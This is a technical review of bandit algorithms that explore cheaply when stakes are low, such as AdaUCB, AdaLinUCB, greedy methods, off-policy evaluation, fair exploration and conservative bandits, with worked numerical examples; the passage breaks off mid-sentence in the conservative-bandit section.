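In an opportunistic bandit, each round has a load Lₜ between 0 and 1, which the algorithm observes before it chooses. The load measures how much is at stake, such as the price of a crop or the traffic on a network. Action k has a nominal reward X, which is random with a fixed mean uₖ, and the algorithm receives Lₜ times X. Regret is measured in these multiplied rewards:

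$$R(T)=u^{*}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t\Big]-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,[L_t X_{a_t,t}],$$

where u* is the highest of the means and aₜ is the action chosen in round t. An action whose mean is 0.2 below the best one costs 0.18 at a load of 0.9 and only 0.02 at a load of 0.1. But the algorithm sees the nominal reward either way, so it learns as much from the cheap trial as from the expensive one.

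Wu and colleagues' algorithm, AdaUCB, is a UCB method with a bonus that shrinks as the load rises. It chooses the action with the highest index:

$$\text{index}_k=m_k+\sqrt{\frac{(1-\tilde L_t)\,\alpha\log t}{n_k}}.$$

Here mₖ is the action's average nominal reward so far, nₖ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen it, and α is a constant that sets how much the algorithm explores. L̃ₜ is the load, rescaled so that it is 0 at or below a lower threshold and 1 at or above an upper one. If the algorithm has tried an action 25 times by round 1,000 and α is 0.51, the bonus is 0.38 when L̃ₜ is 0, half that when L̃ₜ is 0.75, and zero when L̃ₜ is 1. So AdaUCB behaves like ordinary UCB when the load is at or below the lower threshold and only exploits when it is at or above the upper one. R-UCB, by contrast, lowered its rate of random choices in risky contexts but left its UCB bonus at full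 size.

### Why low-load trials are enough

The simplest case has two actions with fixed rewards that differ by Δ, and a load that alternates between a low level, ε₀, and a high level, 1 − ε₁. Neither ε₀ nor ε₁ is an exploration rate here. If the lower threshold is ε₀ and the upper threshold is 1, the bonus at high load is √(ε₁/(1 − ε₀)) times its size at low load. When ε₀ and ε₁ are both 0.1, it is a third of the size.

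The argument then goes as follows:

1. At low load, the algorithm keeps returning to the worse action until that action's bonus has shrunk to about Δ. This takes about α log t/Δ² trials.
2. At high load, the same number of trials gives the worse action a bonus of only Δ/3. Its index is therefore well below the better action's reward, and the algorithm makes the right choice.
3. The bonus slowly grows again as log t increases, but it reaches Δ at low load long before it does at high load. The algorithm makes the next trial at low load, which shrinks the bonus again.

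Each trial of the worse action at low load costs ε₀Δ. Multiplying this by the number of trials gives the bound that Wu and colleagues prove for this case:

$$R(T)\le \frac{\varepsilon_0\,\alpha\log T}{\Delta}+\text{a constant}.$$

They estimate the regret of ordinary UCB at roughly α(1 + ε₀ − ε₁) log T/(2Δ), assuming it explores evenly across high and low loads. The table compares the two for α = 0.51, Δ = 0.2, T = 10,000 and ε₀ = ε₁ = 0.1, leaving out the constants.

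| | Ordinary UCB | AdaUCB |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of the worse action | about 117 | about 117 |
| Average load during those trials | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Regret | about 11.7 | about 2.3 |

In this calculation, AdaUCB explores as much as UCB but loses a fifth as much, so the reduction in loss comes entirely from when it explores. Bouneffouf's evaluations could not separate the effect of timing from the effect of the total amount of exploration.

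### When rewards are random

Random rewards make the high-load rounds riskier. If the best action has had a run of bad luck, a small bonus may not be enough to bring the algorithm back to it. Wu and colleagues therefore have to prove that the low-load rounds supply enough trials to make a misleading average unlikely. They allow K actions with random rewards and a load that is low with probability ρ and high otherwise. If Δₖ is the gap between action k and the best action, which is action 1, then

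$$R(T)\le 4\,\varepsilon_0\,\alpha\log T\sum_{k>1}\frac{1}{\Delta_k}+\text{a constant},$$

provided that α > 16 and √(ε₁/(1 − ε₀)) < 1/8.

To choose a worse action at high load, the algorithm must overrate it by at least three-quarters of the gap or underrate the best action. The condition on the loads keeps the worse action's bonus below a quarter of the gap, so sampling error must account for at least half the gap. The condition on α ensures enough trials that the probability of such an error falls faster than 1/t. The expected number of wrong choices at high load therefore stays bounded however long the run lasts.

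The proof gives no such guarantee for α = 0.51, the value used in the experiments. Wu and colleagues chose it because it performed better than larger values, and they describe the large α as a device for the analysis. The worked example also fails the condition on the loads, because 1/3 is greater than 1/8. With ε₀ at 0.1, the high load would have to exceed 0.986.

The bound is loose at realistic horizons too. With two actions, α = 16 and the other values as before, it comes to about 295 plus the constant. Choosing between the two actions at random throughout would lose about 545 if high and low loads were equally common. So the theorem shows how regret grows over very long runs, but it doesn't explain the good results at α = 0.51.

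Another theorem covers loads that vary continuously. If the lower and upper thresholds coincide, AdaUCB becomes a true gate that runs ordinary UCB below the threshold and only exploits above it. The bound has the same form, with ε₀ replaced by the average load in rounds below the threshold. For a load spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.05, that average is 0.025, compared with 0.5 over all rounds. Of the theoretical results, this one comes closest to justifying the hard cutoff in the 2012 rule.

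### Free exploration

If the low load is 0, exploring at low load adds no regret, and the first term of the bound disappears. Total expected regret then stays below a constant however long the run lasts, whereas the regret of ordinary UCB grows like log T. Wu and colleagues state this result for values of ε₁ up to about 0.35, but the theorem they derive it from covers only values below 1/64, so the printed condition is probably a slip.

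They also point out that a cruder method would work here, trying the actions in turn when the load is zero and choosing the best one otherwise. Either way, the algorithm has to see how each trial turned out, so showing a document to nobody would be harmless but would teach it nothing.

The constant can be enormous if low-load rounds are rare. One of its terms grows like ρ to the power −(4α − 5), so with α at 16, halving ρ multiplies that term by about 6 × 10¹⁷. The simulations are far more encouraging. AdaUCB clearly beat UCB when only 5% of rounds had a low load. When low-load rounds were very rare, it did worse at first because it put off exploration until they occurred. A short-lived system might never make up for that slow start.

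### Tests on phone networks and a shop

Wu and colleagues tested AdaUCB on data from real phone networks. A virtual operator, which rents capacity instead of owning a network, had to choose among Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint, and earned a higher reward when the network responded faster. AdaUCB's regret was about a third of UCB's. A version that learned its two thresholds from past loads did equally well, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance what counts as a high load.

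The load data came from a different, anonymous operator, so the test couldn't show whether, say, Sprint is the best choice at night but the worst at rush hour because its own network gets congested.

Bouacida, Pande and Liu (2020) used records of three interface tests at the American retailer Target in *An Opportunistic Bandit Approach for User Interface Experimentation*. The actions were versions of a page or feature, and a click gave a reward of 1. They first defined the load as the value of a customer's purchases over the previous 90 days, so an inferior page counted as a larger loss when a big spender saw it. In a second set of runs, the load was the amount of traffic in each 15-minute interval.

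Target had assigned the versions at random. To evaluate an algorithm offline, Bouacida and colleagues went through the log and kept only the events where the algorithm would have shown the version the customer saw. Unlike Bouneffouf's simulations, this method gives unbiased results if the events are independent and their distribution doesn't change. They tuned α separately for UCB and AdaUCB, so a badly chosen exploration rate didn't put UCB at a disadvantage. The table shows how much AdaUCB reduced regret compared with UCB and with a tuned ε-greedy algorithm in which ε decreases over time.

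| Test | Load = purchases, against UCB | Against ε-greedy | Load = traffic, against UCB | Against ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a product page | 78% | 60% | 43% | 9% |
| App home page | 48% | 17% | 30% | 6% |
| Search filters | 71% | 23% | 55% | 14% |

The gains over ε-greedy, the more demanding comparison, are often modest. All the bandit algorithms also collected nearly the same number of clicks, close to what always showing the best version would have collected. Bouacida and colleagues attribute this to the very low click rates. The large percentages are therefore reductions in a loss that was already small.

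Still, this evaluation weights mistakes by their stakes, unlike Bouneffouf's. Two algorithms can get the same number of clicks but show the inferior pages to different people. AdaUCB showed them mostly to customers who spent less, which suits the retailer but gives poorer customers more than their share of the experiments.

Using traffic as the load is harder to justify. Each customer session is a separate round, so a busy interval already counts for more because it contains more sessions. Multiplying each session by the traffic counts traffic twice. A quiet hour is also a less attractive time to explore than the theory suggests, because it supplies fewer observations. A site that experiments on 10% of its visitors gets 100 trials from 1,000 visitors and 1,000 trials from 10,000, at the same average loss per trial. Che and McInerney modeled recommender systems in which traffic changes both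 the loss from exploration and the amount of data it yields. They found that such variation strongly affects the best schedule, so exploring whenever traffic is low isn't a safe rule in their setting.

In all three tests, Bouacida and colleagues also pooled each version's click rate over all customers. They therefore assumed that big spenders and occasional shoppers prefer the same version, although they had the data to compare the two groups.

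### Adding a context

AdaUCB looks for one action that is best in every round. A recommender system usually has to match actions to users, and Guo, Wang and Liu (2019), in *AdaLinUCB*, extended the method to contextual bandits. They describe each available action by a list of features, x, which can include facts about the user. The expected nominal reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the algorithm learns the weights, θ, from past rounds. It chooses the action with the highest value of

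$$x^{\top}\hat\theta+\alpha\sqrt{(1-\tilde L_t)\,x^{\top}A^{-1}x}.$$

The first term is the estimated reward. The matrix A records the features tried so far, and xᵀA⁻¹x is large when the algorithm has rarely tried similar options. For example, if an option has a single feature with value 1 and the algorithm has tried that feature alone 99 times, xᵀA⁻¹x is 0.01. With α = 1.5, the bonus is 0.15 at the lowest load and zero at the highest.

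Sharing the weights lets the algorithm use one user's data to learn about another. It also lets the algorithm apply what it learns in low-load rounds to high-load ones, under the explicit assumption that an action's nominal reward doesn't depend on the load.

Guo and colleagues prove upper bounds on regret that grow like (log T)² for both AdaLinUCB and LinUCB, the standard method without the load adjustment. When the two load levels are equally likely, the main term is proportional to the lower load, ε₀, for AdaLinUCB and to the average load for LinUCB. If the loads are 0.1 and 0.9, the term is five times smaller for AdaLinUCB. But the proof also assumes that the best option has the same features in every round, which excludes much of the variety that contextual bandits are meant to handle.

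In a simulation with 20 actions where half the rounds had zero load, AdaLinUCB's regret after 50,000 rounds was 17.6% of LinUCB's. Guo and colleagues then tested both algorithms on more than four million visits to a Yahoo! news page, and AdaLinUCB earned 17% more reward. The load in that test was the daily sales of an unrelated shop, so it could hardly change which articles readers preferred.

Wang, Bouacida and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to reinforcement learning in *Opportunistic Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, where all the rewards in an attempt are multiplied by a factor that the agent sees at the start. They prove a regret bound of only the same order as that of the ordinary algorithm, UCRL2. In three small simulated worlds, with the factor at zero in about half of the attempts, their version had 13% to 26% less regret than UCRL2 after 1,000 attempts. One of these worlds has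 a cliff, but because the factor stays the same throughout an attempt, it makes the agent more careful on important attempts, not near the cliff's edge in particular.

### What has to carry over

These results apply to the real world only if the best action at low stakes is also the best at high stakes. In the model this is true by definition, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

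Wu and colleagues' example of crop and livestock treatments fits the premise well. Pork prices ranged from $0.46 to $1.28 a pound between 2014 and 2017. Suppose one treatment produces 10 pounds less meat per animal than another. Trying it costs the farmer $4.60 per animal at the lowest price and $12.80 at the highest, but the animals respond to it in the same way at either price, so it is the worse treatment at both. A single farm is also too small for its experiments to affect the market price.

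The premise fails for the documents in Bouneffouf's recommender. On holiday, a salesperson might open a travel guide 20% of the time and a price list 2% of the time. In a client meeting, they might open the travel guide 1% of the time and the price list 30%. After trials on holiday, AdaUCB would rank the travel guide higher, and it would keep that ranking in the meeting, where its exploration bonus for the price list is close to zero.

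Engineers can sometimes make a low-stakes context resemble a high-stakes one. For example, they can look for the best settings for a phone mast at peak load by adding dummy traffic during a quiet period until the total resembles the peak. If the network gives the dummy traffic low priority, a bad setting does little harm to real calls. It is harder to recreate the conditions of a client meeting without the stakes.

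The ranking of actions doesn't always have to stay the same. Suppose the better pork treatment costs an extra $8 per animal and adds 10 pounds of meat. Those 10 pounds sell for $3.40 less than the extra cost at the lowest price and $4.80 more at the highest, so the best choice depends on the price. But the farmer can still learn about the 10-pound gain from a trial at the low price, then calculate which treatment is better at other prices.

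*Contextual Bandits With Cross-Learning* (Balseiro, Golrezaei and colleagues, 2018) studies this weaker requirement. In its model, trying an action in one context reveals what it would have earned in all the others. With C contexts, K actions and T rounds, learning each context separately gives regret of order √(CKT), up to logarithmic factors. Cross-learning reduces this to √(KT), which is ten times smaller with 100 contexts. The main example is an auction where the winner pays their own bid. Once a bidder knows whether a bid won, they can work out what it would have earned if the item had been worth more or less to them.

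They also analyze partial cross-learning, where only some contexts inform each other. If 100 contexts form four groups and a trial is informative only within its group, the improvement falls from a factor of ten to about five. When the relationship between contexts can be arbitrary, no algorithm can in general do better than learning about each context separately, which a gate prevents in the critical ones. However, their algorithms did better than standard ones on real auction data, where the premise probably held only approximately.

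Recent theory extends the idea to actions that also reveal something about other actions. For example, a bidder can often infer how higher bids would have done. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Cross-Learning Contextual Bandits with Graphical Feedback* (Huang and Huang, 2025) proves that regret can then grow like √(mT), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the size of the largest set of actions that reveal nothing about one another. The number of contexts affects the bound only through a logarithm. Huang and Huang verified the main theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language. But their model assumes that every observation is valid in every context, so the theorem can't help a designer decide whether observations from a holiday apply to a client meeting.

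Bouneffouf's first rule makes the premise harder to satisfy because it explores most in the contexts least like the critical ones. In the earlier example, it explored far more on holiday than at a café lunch with a client, although the café is surely the better place to learn what works at a restaurant lunch with a client. AdaUCB can explore whenever the load is low, even if the round otherwise closely resembles a high-load one. Guo and colleagues note that the 2012 rule relies on the implicit assumption that the system has already explored the critical contexts enough.

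## What is lost when critical contexts are never explored

If the best action in a critical context differs from the best one elsewhere, a system that never explores there may repeat the same mistake permanently. Suppose 20% of rounds are critical, and in those rounds action A gives a reward of 0.6, action B gives 0.8, and action C causes a loss of H. The system tried B a few times early on, got low rewards by chance, and now ranks A highest. With ε = 0, it never tries B again in a critical context, so it loses 0.2 in every critical round, or 0.04T over T rounds.

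An exploration floor of ε = 0.1 eventually corrects the mistake, because the random draws keep picking B until its estimate recovers. But the draws continue after that, and each of the three actions is equally likely. Once the system rates B highest, a draw of A loses 0.2 and a draw of C loses 0.8 + H, so the average loss per critical round is

$$\frac{0.1}{3}\,(0.2)+\frac{0.1}{3}\,(0.8+H)=\frac{0.1}{3}\,(1+H).$$

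This equals 0.2 when H = 5. A permanent floor is worthwhile only if C does less harm than that. R-UCB's floor of 0.1 may therefore be suitable when exploration risks showing someone an irrelevant document, but not when it risks giving them a dangerous drug dose.

The comparison assumes that the system will certainly get stuck on A. If it gets stuck with probability q, the two losses are equal at H = 6q − 1. With q = 1/2, the floor is worthwhile only if H is below 2. With q below 1/6, it isn't worthwhile even if C does no harm and yields zero reward.

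### Fading floors and excluded actions

A designer can also lower the floor gradually as evidence accumulates, or leave C out of the random draw. The table compares these options for H = 50, with clicks as the rewards from A and B and a system that starts out wrongly preferring A. With click rewards, about 25 trials of B are enough to show fairly reliably that it beats A. The fading floor stays at 0.1 for the first 750 critical rounds, which supply those 25 trials, and then falls to 75/n in the nth critical round.

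| Policy in critical contexts | Loss over 2,000 critical rounds | Loss over 200,000 critical rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration, stuck on A | 400 | 40,000 |
| Permanent floor of 0.1 | about 3,500 | about 340,000 |
| Fading floor | about 2,700 | about 8,500 |
| Permanent floor of 0.1 without C | about 110 | about 2,100 |

Over the shorter run, staying stuck on A loses less than either floor that includes C, because 25 trials of C lose about 1,270. Over the longer run, the fading floor loses only about a fifth as much as the system that never explores. The system can still get stuck if the floor fades too fast. A floor that shrinks like 1/n gives every action an unlimited number of trials in the long run, but one that shrinks like 1/n² gives only a limited number.

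Excluding C does best in both columns, but the designer has to know in advance that C is the harmful action. The designer may learn this from an expert, or from recognizable damage that C also does in ordinary contexts. If the expert excludes B by mistake, the system goes back to losing 0.2 per critical round.

The floor also has to apply within the critical contexts, not just on average. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) gives a counterexample with two contexts and two actions. The first action earns 1 in the first context and 2 in the second, while the other earns 2 and 1. Each action must earn at least 0.1 in total across the two contexts. With a single context, such a quota makes a purely exploiting algorithm keep using both actions, which corrects its estimates, but with two contexts the algorithm can match each action to the wrong context, meet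 both quotas and keep earning 1 per round instead of 2.

### How often exploitation gets stuck

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when decoys can cause pure exploitation to get stuck for good. Roughly, a decoy is a suboptimal action whose true average reward could be the highest available, given what the designer has assumed about the problem. In the example, A is a decoy if those assumptions allow 0.6 to be the highest average reward. If the designer knew that some action has an average reward of at least 0.7 in critical contexts, enough trials of A would rule it out, and the system would move on to B.

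If there is a decoy, an algorithm that starts with one trial of each action in each context provably has some chance of choosing it for ever. If there is none, the algorithm's regret provably grows only logarithmically. The chance of getting stuck can be very small, and it depends on how much can be learned about one context from another. There are no decoys when rewards are a linear function of sufficiently varied contexts, but almost every problem has one when the designer assumes only that similar contexts have similar rewards.

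The second case is closer to Bouneffouf's recommender, which chooses documents by looking up similar past contexts. Exploring in ordinary contexts helps rule out a decoy in critical ones only if the designer has assumed some connection between the two kinds of context.

A small chance of getting stuck may be acceptable if the system won't run for long. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, split the regret of exploitation into a temporary cost of testing poor actions and a lasting cost of settling on one:

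$$R_{\text{linear}}=T\sum_i \delta_i\,P(\text{the algorithm settles on action } i),$$

where δᵢ is the gap between action i and the best action. With a gap of 0.2, 100 critical rounds to come and a 10% chance of settling on A, the expected lasting cost is only 2.

They reduce that chance without random exploration by giving each action the score (S + α)/(N + β), where S is its number of successes and N its number of trials. Suppose B fails on its first trial and A succeeds. Pure exploitation would then abandon B. With α = β = 5, B scores 5/6, or 0.83. A's score falls below 0.83 after about four trials at its usual success rate, so the algorithm tries B again.

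Raising α and β reduces the lasting loss exponentially but increases the temporary loss. With well-chosen values, this method matched or beat Thompson sampling and other leading algorithms in simulations. However, the rewards in this model are all 0 or 1, so no failure is worse than any other, and the algorithm starts by trying every action once, which in a critical context would include C. The method is therefore better suited to choosing between A and B once someone has excluded C.

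### Learning from varied contexts

The case for a floor weakens if the system learns enough without one. Kannan and colleagues' result about random variation in contexts is one example, and *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) proves another. In its model, a context is a list of features x, and action i has an expected reward of xᵀβᵢ, where the algorithm must learn the weights βᵢ.

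The simplest case has two actions and one feature, x, that is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. If the first action has the higher estimated weight, exploitation chooses it whenever x is positive and the other whenever x is negative. Each action gets about half the trials however wrong the estimates are, so the estimates improve and the mistakes stop.

The general condition is covariate diversity, a covariate being another word for a feature. It requires a positive number λ₀ such that, for every vector u,

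$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u\ge 0\}\big]\Big)\ge\lambda_0 .$$

Each u cuts the space of contexts in half through the origin. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures how much the contexts in one half vary in the direction where they vary least. With two actions, exploitation always makes such a cut, assigning one action to each side. The condition therefore ensures that exploitation regularly tries both actions, in contexts varied enough to reveal all their weights. Under this condition and some standard assumptions, Bastani and colleagues prove that the regret of pure exploitation grows like log T, the best rate any algorithm can achieve in this setting.

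The condition rules out a fixed term, or intercept, in the rewards, which many real problems need. If an action can be better or worse by the same amount in every context, bad luck can make it look worse in all of them, and exploitation then drops it.

A feature that is 1 in critical contexts and 0 elsewhere causes similar trouble. It violates covariate diversity because one possible cut selects only contexts where the feature is 0, and those can't reveal how being in a critical context changes an action's reward. Coding the feature as +1 and −1 can satisfy the condition, but the model then assumes that any gain in an action's reward in critical contexts is matched by an equal loss in ordinary ones. Covariate diversity is therefore hard to reconcile with a critical context that has its own best action. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) adds that the promising results for exploration-free methods also come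 from settings that don't change over time.

### Exploring only when exploitation fails

Since a designer often can't tell in advance whether the condition holds, Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm called Greedy-First:

1. Exploit for the first t₀ rounds.
2. After each later round, add up xxᵀ over the rounds in which the algorithm chose a given action, and compute the smallest eigenvalue of the total. Do this for every action.
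3. If the result for any action is below λ₀t/4, switch for good to an algorithm with forced exploration. Otherwise keep exploiting.

With the single feature above, λ₀ is 1/6 and the threshold at round 1,000 is about 42. An action with 500 trials typically scores about 167 and passes, while one with 60 trials scores about 20 and triggers the switch.

The test checks whether an action has had enough varied trials, not whether it is safe. An action that is never the best in any context always triggers the switch eventually, because a good algorithm rarely tries it. In the example, C could trigger forced exploration for this reason. Bastani and colleagues suggest that a person could decide at that point to drop the action instead. With a gate, the same test could run only on critical contexts and alert an expert while the system keeps exploiting.

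"Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits" reports 1,000 simulations of 10,000 rounds in each of four scenarios, with two actions and three features. In the two scenarios with covariate diversity, pure exploitation did best and Greedy-First never switched to exploring. In the other two, an added intercept removed that diversity, and pure exploitation lost reward at a steady rate on average. Greedy-First beat all the other algorithms there, although it switched in only 69 runs of one scenario and 139 of the other. Exploitation usually worked even without covariate diversity, and Greedy-First gained most of its advantage by detecting the minority of runs where exploitation failed.

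The algorithms were also tested on medical data, with a reward of 1 for the right classification or dose and 0 otherwise. Exploitation matched the best algorithms on EEG and eye-movement data, but it got stuck making suboptimal choices on fetal heart rate records, where Greedy-First did best.

The fourth dataset concerned doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Pure exploitation scored best, although it never gave the high dose. Few patients needed that dose, so over a short run, ignoring it lowered the score less than learning when to use it. Bastani and colleagues point out that exploitation would do badly if mistakes were worse for patients who needed the high dose than for others. Like Bouneffouf's average click rate, the overall score doesn't show what happens in the rare cases.

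### Missing data in the logs

Suppressing exploration also makes it harder to evaluate a better policy later. Companies often estimate how a new policy would perform from the old policy's records, before exposing anyone to it. This is called off-policy evaluation, and the standard method reweights the recorded rewards:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i,$$

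where π₀ is the old policy's probability of choosing action aᵢ in context xᵢ, π is the new policy's, and rᵢ is the reward. Suppose the old policy chose B with probability 0.05 in 2,000 critical rounds, and the new one would always choose it. The log contains about 100 trials of B, each with a weight of 20, so the estimate comes out at about 0.8, as it should.

If the old policy never chose B, the log contains no trials of it and the estimate is 0. B then looks worse than A, and more data from the same policy won't correct this. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) show in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the method in effect counts the reward of every such action as zero. This makes untried actions look too bad when rewards are positive, and too good when the log records losses as negative numbers. With losses, C would appear to cause no harm in a critical context because the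 gate had kept the policy from trying it there.

In one numerical example, rewards range from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1, and a bad one is worth −0.7. If the bad policy chooses untried actions 60% of the time, reweighting can favor it even with unlimited data. For instance, if those actions all earn −1, they contribute −0.6 to the policy's value, and the estimate omits that contribution.

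Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies: banning untried actions, predicting their rewards with a model, and considering only new policies that rarely choose them. They found the third particularly effective. But each either relies on extrapolation or keeps the new policy close to the old one, so a system that always chooses A may keep choosing it.

Very small probabilities also make estimates noisy. If the old policy chose B with probability 0.001, it would try B about twice in 2,000 rounds, and each trial would have a weight of 1,000. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that with little data, this noise can produce a larger error than leaving the action out.

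A minimum exploration rate that fades over time can preserve most of the information. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) allows an action to have zero probability in some batches as long as it had positive probability in at least one. A period of exploration can therefore support later evaluations, provided the rewards haven't changed since.

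There may also be useful data near the gate's threshold. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses contexts near which the old policy chose both actions in question. A hard gate allows random trials in contexts just below the threshold, which are similar to the unexplored contexts just above it. The 2012 rule would produce few such trials, because ε is almost zero just below the threshold.

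For lists of recommendations, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different source of randomness, the users' clicks. Users vary in which items they click even if the system always shows the same ranking, so the method reweights by the probability of a click instead of the probability of the ranking. This can estimate what would happen if a document moved from eighth place to first, but it can't evaluate a document that the system never showed.

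### Bounds instead of estimates

Even when the log has no data on an action in critical contexts, it may be possible to bound the new policy's value. Suppose the new policy chooses B in critical contexts, which are 20% of the total, and matches the old policy elsewhere, where the average reward is 0.7. If B's reward must lie between 0 and 1, the new policy's overall value is between 0.56 and 0.76. If B's reward could be as low as −50, like C's, the lower bound drops to about −9.4.

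*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) finds that bounds of this kind are informative when the group without data is small relative to the effect. If only 1% of contexts were critical and rewards ranged from 0 to 1, the overall average would be uncertain by just 0.01, but B's reward in the critical contexts could still be anything from 0 to 1.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the range by assuming that an action's expected reward can't change by more than L for each unit of distance between contexts. Suppose B has an expected reward of 0.75 in an ordinary context at a distance of 0.2 from the critical one. With L = 0.5, its expected reward in the critical context must be between 0.65 and 0.85, so we know B is better than A, whose expected reward is 0.6, without ever trying B there. With L = 1, the range is 0.55 to 0.95, so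 B could be better or worse than A.

Khan and colleagues had high-stakes settings in mind, where trying every action may be unethical or too expensive. Their method shows how strong an assumption the designer needs to reach a conclusion. The designer still has to use knowledge of the subject to choose the value of L and the distance measure, and that measure, like the similarity test, can leave out what matters.

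### Randomization in health apps

Some trials of health apps combine random choices with a ban on unsuitable ones, much like the floor that leaves out C. HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, could send a suggestion at five points in the day. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) reports that in the first trial, the app suggested a walk with probability 0.3, a break from sitting with probability 0.3, and otherwise sent nothing, for an average of three suggestions a day. A 2021 version of the paper adds that the researchers restricted the feasible options based on the person's context.

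An app could send nothing while someone is driving and randomize the rest of the time. This ban sacrifices little useful information, because nobody needs to know whether a driver would respond to a suggestion to take a walk. But a gate that turns off all randomness in a critical context also stops the system from comparing options that might be acceptable there.

The random choices remained useful after the trial. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) uses data from the first study, which had 37 participants, to design the learning algorithm for a 90-day successor and to build a simulator for testing that algorithm. In a later trial with 91 users, described in *Did we personalize?* (2023), the app sent suggestions with fixed probabilities for a week. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) draws on several HeartSteps trials to build a new simulator.

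Oralytics, an app that reminds dental patients to brush their teeth, kept randomizing whether to send a prompt while it learned. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 people in which the algorithm made two decisions a day for each person over 70 days. The algorithm used a smooth S-shaped function to turn the estimated benefit of a prompt into a probability of sending it. As the estimates became more certain, the probability could settle at an intermediate value instead of going to 0 or 1. The researchers chose this function to make the algorithm's behavior more stable and easier to replicate.

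They then checked whether what the algorithm seemed to have learned could be chance. Using data from 72 participants, they took each of 16 situations, reran the trial 500 times in a simulator where prompts had no benefit in that situation, and compared the results with the real trial. The algorithm had learned that a prompt helped in the evening if the person had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It had also learned that a prompt didn't help in the morning if the person was already brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. In a third situation, the apparent learning was probably chance. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) has since reused the trial's records of brushing times and prompts.

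These trials are better evidence for the value of randomization than for its safety in critical contexts, because a badly timed toothbrushing reminder does little harm. When the Oralytics software couldn't build a prompt schedule, it sent each prompt with probability 0.5, which is reasonable for these reminders but would be reckless for drug doses.

### Who bears the exploration

A gate also changes who receives the random actions. Suppose a system explores at a rate of 0.1 everywhere, and the designer then stops exploration in the 20% of contexts that are critical but keeps the overall rate at 0.1. The rate in ordinary contexts rises to 0.125. Someone who is never in a critical context now gets a random action in 12.5% of rounds, while someone who is in one 60% of the time gets a random action in 5%. If what the system learns in ordinary contexts also applies in critical ones, the second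 person benefits from trials run mostly on people like the first.

Exploring where it does the least harm minimizes the total loss, but it can be very unfair. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* proves that any policy with the lowest possible regret divides the burden of exploration between groups in the least fair way, placing it on the most disadvantaged groups when possible. The paper proposes using the Nash bargaining solution instead, which maximizes the product of the groups' gains from cooperating.

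For example, suppose two groups need the same 100 trials, and each trial means a loss of 0.1 for the first group or 0.2 for the second. Learning alone, they would lose 10 and 20. The joint plan with the smallest total loss runs all the trials on the first group, which loses 10, the same as it would alone, while the second group loses nothing. The Nash solution gives each group 50 trials, so they lose 5 and 10, half of what each would lose alone. The total loss is then 15 instead of 10. In the paper's setting, the loss of efficiency is small, and a case study on warfarin examines how the burden is divided across races and age groups.

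Dividing exploration equally would be a poor rule if a trial in a critical context could kill someone. But a designer can first exclude harmful actions, then divide the remaining exploration more evenly or limit how much any one person is exposed to.

Sparing a group from exploration can also be unfair to it. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) warns that some subgroups may bear too much of the exploration. It also warns that always giving patients the treatment that currently looks best may slow learning and create unfairness through lack of information.

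## Limiting losses against a trusted baseline

A gate determines when a system may explore. Other methods limit how much it may lose by exploring, or which actions it may try. Many of them rely on a baseline policy, a way of acting that people already trust, such as a website's current layout or a standard treatment.

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical company, Zonlex, that earns money from clicks on its website. The manager hopes a bandit algorithm will find better content, but the company needs cash and can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. Testing alternatives on 10% of the traffic would stay within that limit, but it could take too long to find the best one if several are almost equally good.

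### Saving up for exploration

If the baseline has an average reward of μ₀ and aₛ is the action chosen in round s, the manager's condition is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\quad\text{for every round } t,$$

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to lose. The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows in each round:

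1. Compute an upper and a lower confidence bound for each action's average reward.
2. Propose the action with the highest upper bound, as ordinary UCB would.
3. Calculate the budget pessimistically, counting the proposed action and all past choices at their lower bounds.
4. If the result is zero or more, take the proposed action. Otherwise follow the baseline.

Suppose μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried action has a lower bound of 0, so a trial could reduce the budget by 0.45. The algorithm therefore follows the baseline for nine rounds and tries something new in the tenth.

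As evidence accumulates, the lower bounds rise and the algorithm counts its old trials more favorably, but this can take many rounds. Suppose the only alternative has an average reward of 0.6, the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the designer wants 99% confidence. With the simplest confidence bounds in the paper, the algorithm would follow the baseline for about 1,600 rounds in total, losing 160 units of reward. The true budget would never be at risk, because the alternative is better than the baseline, but the algorithm couldn't tell that from the early data.

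With K alternatives, the regret over T rounds is at most of order

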